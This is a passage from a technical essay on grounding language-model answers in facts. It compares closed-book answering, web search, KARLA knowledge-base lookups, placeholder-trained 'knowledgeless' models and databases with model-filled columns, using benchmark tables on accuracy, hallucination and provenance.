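| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

Search helped the smaller models most, because they remembered less. All four models now have successors, which may search better.

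The models did worse on changed facts partly because they skipped the search for 6 to 12.5% of those questions and got all of them wrong. When a model searched and still failed, the search was usually at fault. For Haiku 4.5, annotators blamed 39% of such failures on changed facts on a badly worded query, 48% on outdated or inadequate sources, and 13% on misuse of a good source. The Google pipeline did better, but it both searched every time and used a different search engine, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

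Search also introduced some errors. Haiku 4.5 used search on 681 of the questions about older facts. Without search, it had answered 438 of these incorrectly and 243 correctly. Searching corrected 295 of the wrong answers but made 33 of the right ones wrong.

The models' stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely with search switched on. For GPT-5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, so overconfidence alone could produce a gap of at most 0.093. GPT-5 must also have given low confidence to some right answers.

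In longer answers, a model may cite a real page and then add details the page does not contain. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about law, research, medicine and programming in three-turn conversations. For all but the programming questions, software fetched the cited sources and checked each claim against the full text. Web search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking.

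On the research questions, they measured two kinds of failure separately, in percent:

| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

Search removed most of the bad references but left many unsupported details. One answer correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the benchmark's questions must have answers that do not change over time. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that the models often could not open the PDF files in which most research appears. Some unsupported claims may still be true, because the test is whether the cited source supports them.

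Even with the right passage in the prompt, a model may answer from memory. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) tested this by swapping facts between entities in YAGO, a large public knowledge base. Bulgaria, for example, received all of Slovakia's facts. When the prompt included an entity's new facts, the base version of Qwen3-4B gave the new value for 89 to 93% of questions about less popular entities, but for only 77.8% of questions about the most popular quarter of entities. In one case the prompt gave Bulgaria's date of creation as 1 January 1993, but the model answered 1 January 1946, which was not the real date either. A larger model trained to follow instructions might use the prompt more reliably.

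If the search finds nothing useful, the model is back to closed-book use, with the same incentive to guess.

### Looking up values while writing

KARLA, Crespin and colleagues' system, inserts the stored value directly into the text, so the model's memory cannot override it. Suppose the model is writing about the film director Giuseppe Tornatore and has reached "was born in". It generates a special token for the relation "birthplace", followed by his name. Software then pauses the model and searches YAGO for the matching entity. It selects ten candidates with similar names or descriptions, and a small language model picks one. The software inserts the stored birthplace, Bagheria, with a short description, and the model continues writing.

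If the store holds several values, such as a person's awards, the software picks one at random. That works in a biography but not when someone asks for every award.

To train the model, the researchers needed text that already contained lookups. They sampled facts from YAGO and had GPT-5 mini write about 37,000 paragraphs in which every sampled fact was marked. Each of the 99 relations appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 times, so the model also saw enough examples of rare ones. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models to minimize

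loss = −(m₁ log p₁ + m₂ log p₂ + … + mₙ log pₙ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the training text. The factor m is 0 for tokens that came from the store and 1 for all others. In the Tornatore example, training makes the lookup more probable but does not teach the model to produce "Bagheria" itself. In 10% of the training lookups, the researchers replaced the value with a failure marker, so that the model would learn to continue when the store has no answer.

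The model can look up entities it never saw in training, because it only has to copy a name from the text and choose one of 99 relations. In paragraphs about new subjects, it wrote the right name in over 99% of lookups and chose the right relation in 87 to 91%. A model with no information about "9-hydroxyrisperidone" needs a description identifying it as a drug to determine which relations apply. Without descriptions, accuracy on questions about obscure entities fell by 13 to 23 points.

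The researchers compared KARLA with the original Qwen3 models, tested both closed-book and with all of YAGO's facts about the entity in the prompt. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of correct answers to 1,399 questions about entities with few Wikipedia readers, and the second is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that Wikipedia supported.

| Parameters | Closed-book | Facts in the prompt | KARLA |
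|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.4 / 22.8 | 54.5 / 53.1 | 78.6 / 53.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3 / 23.7 | 55.0 / 55.5 | 79.0 / 53.7 |
| 4 billion | 23.4 / 24.2 | 56.2 / 56.8 | 80.9 / 58.9 |
| 8 billion | 27.3 / 26.4 | 58.7 / 58.2 | 80.6 / 57.3 |

On the short questions, the smallest KARLA model did almost as well as the largest, so model size hardly matters when the store supplies the answer. The questions were easier than most real ones in one respect, because ambiguous names had been replaced with exact Wikipedia titles.

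According to the paper's text, KARLA did better on biographies than putting the facts in the prompt, but the paper's figures show this for only one of the four sizes. KARLA did make more claims with about the same accuracy. Over 40% of its claims still lacked support, because the model writes most of a biography itself. The store supplied only 22% of the text in the researchers' test paragraphs.

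Changing the values of facts without retraining the model works well. After the researchers swapped the facts in YAGO, KARLA gave the new value for 96.1% of 1,072 questions with no further training, and popularity made little difference. Putting the facts in the prompt gave 87.3% accuracy overall. Models fine-tuned on the new facts needed hundreds of training steps to reach acceptable accuracy.

Adding a relation or deleting a fact is harder. A new relation needs its own token, and therefore more training. A deleted fact may still appear in answers, because the model falls back on its memory when a lookup fails, and that memory may still hold the old value. In a test where every lookup failed, the largest model got 27.2% of the obscure questions right, the same as without KARLA. But the software can detect which lookups failed, so it can mark the words that came from memory.

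### Training a model to remember less

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (*Knowledgeless Language Models*, 2026) tried to prevent the model from learning facts about named things. Before training, they used software to replace the names of people, places, organisations and works with numbered placeholders, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" might become "Person 74 was born in Place 12". A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document, so the model can follow who did what, but the numbers carry no meaning across documents. Dates and quantities stay in the text.

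When someone asks the model a question, software replaces the names in the question and the supplied documents in the same way. The model answers with a placeholder, and the software restores the name.

The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch that differed only in the placeholders. The table shows the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. For the last three rows, the models received five Wikipedia passages chosen by word matching.

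| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions, with passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims), with passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The paper reports a 20 to 25% improvement with passages, which fits the two question sets but not FEVER, where the improvement was 6%. The knowledgeless model also abstained on more questions (17 to 20%, compared with 10 to 13%). When the models could choose whether to search, the share of Natural Questions answers that the evidence didn't support fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

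The knowledgeless model's advantage was larger when the right passage was missing. It scored 62.7 to the standard model's 54.3 without the passage, and 89.4 to 86.1 with it. It is unclear how a model with almost no stored facts scored 62.7 without the right passage. Other passages may have contained the answer, or the task may have had few enough options for guesses to succeed.

The model mainly loses the ability to answer when there is no good document. The method also depends on the software that finds names, which missed about 13% of them in a small check. This software treats "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as two people, so the model may fail to connect facts about him. There is also no easy way to convert an existing model. Further training with placeholders lowered a standard model's closed-book accuracy only from 34.1% to 28.5%, whereas training from scratch lowered it to 2.9%.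 The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters and were trained on a tiny fraction of the text used for commercial models, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold at that scale.

### Filling the gaps in a database

Sometimes a database holds most of what a query needs but lacks a column. *Hybrid Querying Over Relational Databases and Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 120 such questions over four databases. In one example, the user wants only the superheroes published by Marvel, but the database lists just the heroes and their full names, not their publishers. The model generates a table of heroes and publishers, and an SQL query joins it to the stored table.

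The same method would work for someone who wants the large US counties that are mostly desert. The Census table has the areas but no column for desert. With the model's answers in a table of their own, the query might read:

`SELECT c.name, c.land_area FROM counties c JOIN model_answers m ON c.id = m.id WHERE c.land_area > 5000 AND m.mostly_desert = 'yes'`

The software should apply the area condition first, which leaves 58 counties outside Alaska instead of over 3,000. It can then ask the model about each one and store the answer under the county's identifier. Because the database supplies the rows, the model can't invent a county or leave one out, and spelling differences can't prevent the two tables from matching. The model can still give wrong values, which affect which rows pass the filter. If it misclassified 10% of the 58 counties, about six would be wrongly included or excluded. The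 average area calculated for desert counties would then be wrong, even though the area of each county was right.

The software should store the origin of each value alongside it. For a database value, the origin is the table and its date. For a retrieved value, it is the page and the passage, since a link to a real page does not show that the page supports the claim. For a value the model produced from memory, it is the model, the prompt and the date. Anything calculated from several values needs the origins of all of them.

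Without these labels, a later user can't tell a measured area from a model's guess, and nobody can find the guesses again when a better model or a real source appears. If another model retrieves an unlabelled guess from the database, the guess will look like independent confirmation, much as invented references do once Google Scholar lists them.

### How the designs compare with closed-book use

| | Closed-book | Retrieval | KARLA | Knowledgeless model with retrieval | Database with model-filled columns |
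|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good on well-known facts, poor on obscure ones | Usually higher, if the search finds the right page | High for values in the store | Depends on the passages | As stored for database columns, closed-book for the rest |
| Coverage | Any subject, with hidden gaps | Whatever the search can reach, then memory | The store's entities and relations, then memory | Little beyond the passages | The database's rows, with any column |
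| Freshness | Ends with the training data | As current as the pages found | As current as the store | As current as the passages | Current for stored columns only |
| Traceability | None | A page, which may not support the claim | A triple for each inserted value | The passages supplied | A row for stored values, a prompt for the others |
| Cost | One model call | One call, plus about a cent for search | Fine-tuning once, then lookups | Training from scratch, then retrieval | Up to one call per missing value |
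| Empty result | Only if the model abstains | Only if the model abstains | The lookup fails, but the model continues | More frequent abstention | Reliable if the conditions use stored columns |

Giving a model access to a current source does not guarantee a current answer. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model trained to search from the outset correctly answered 34.6% of questions about facts that never change, but only 9.1% of those about fast-changing facts.

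If a lookup returns nothing, the store lacks the fact, but the fact may still be true. Wikidata once left out Yann LeCun's US citizenship, so a query for it would have returned nothing. Only an explicit entry, like the "no value" for Alan Turing's spouse, records that no answer exists.

Closed-book use remains reasonable for ordinary questions about well-documented subjects. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took factual questions from real chatbot conversations, such as whether e-cigarette batteries can explode. Software broke the answers into claims and checked them against Google results. On a scale from 0 to 1, search changed the factuality score from 0.890 to 0.896 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.878 to 0.852 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly, from 0.867 to 0.916. Search helped far more with Kale's questions, which ask for one exact fact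 at a particular date and so are closer to database queries.

It is also reasonable when no store has the information, when the user can't send a private question to a search service, or when someone will check every value anyway. Cost matters mainly for very large jobs. At Kale's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, filling in a million values with one search each would cost $10,000, plus the cost of processing the text the model has to read.

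A language model without access to outside sources is a poor choice for questions about obscure but real subjects. When Fan, Delsad and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and papers, the models abstained less often than they did for invented ones, probably because their training data contained just enough about the real ones to produce a guess.
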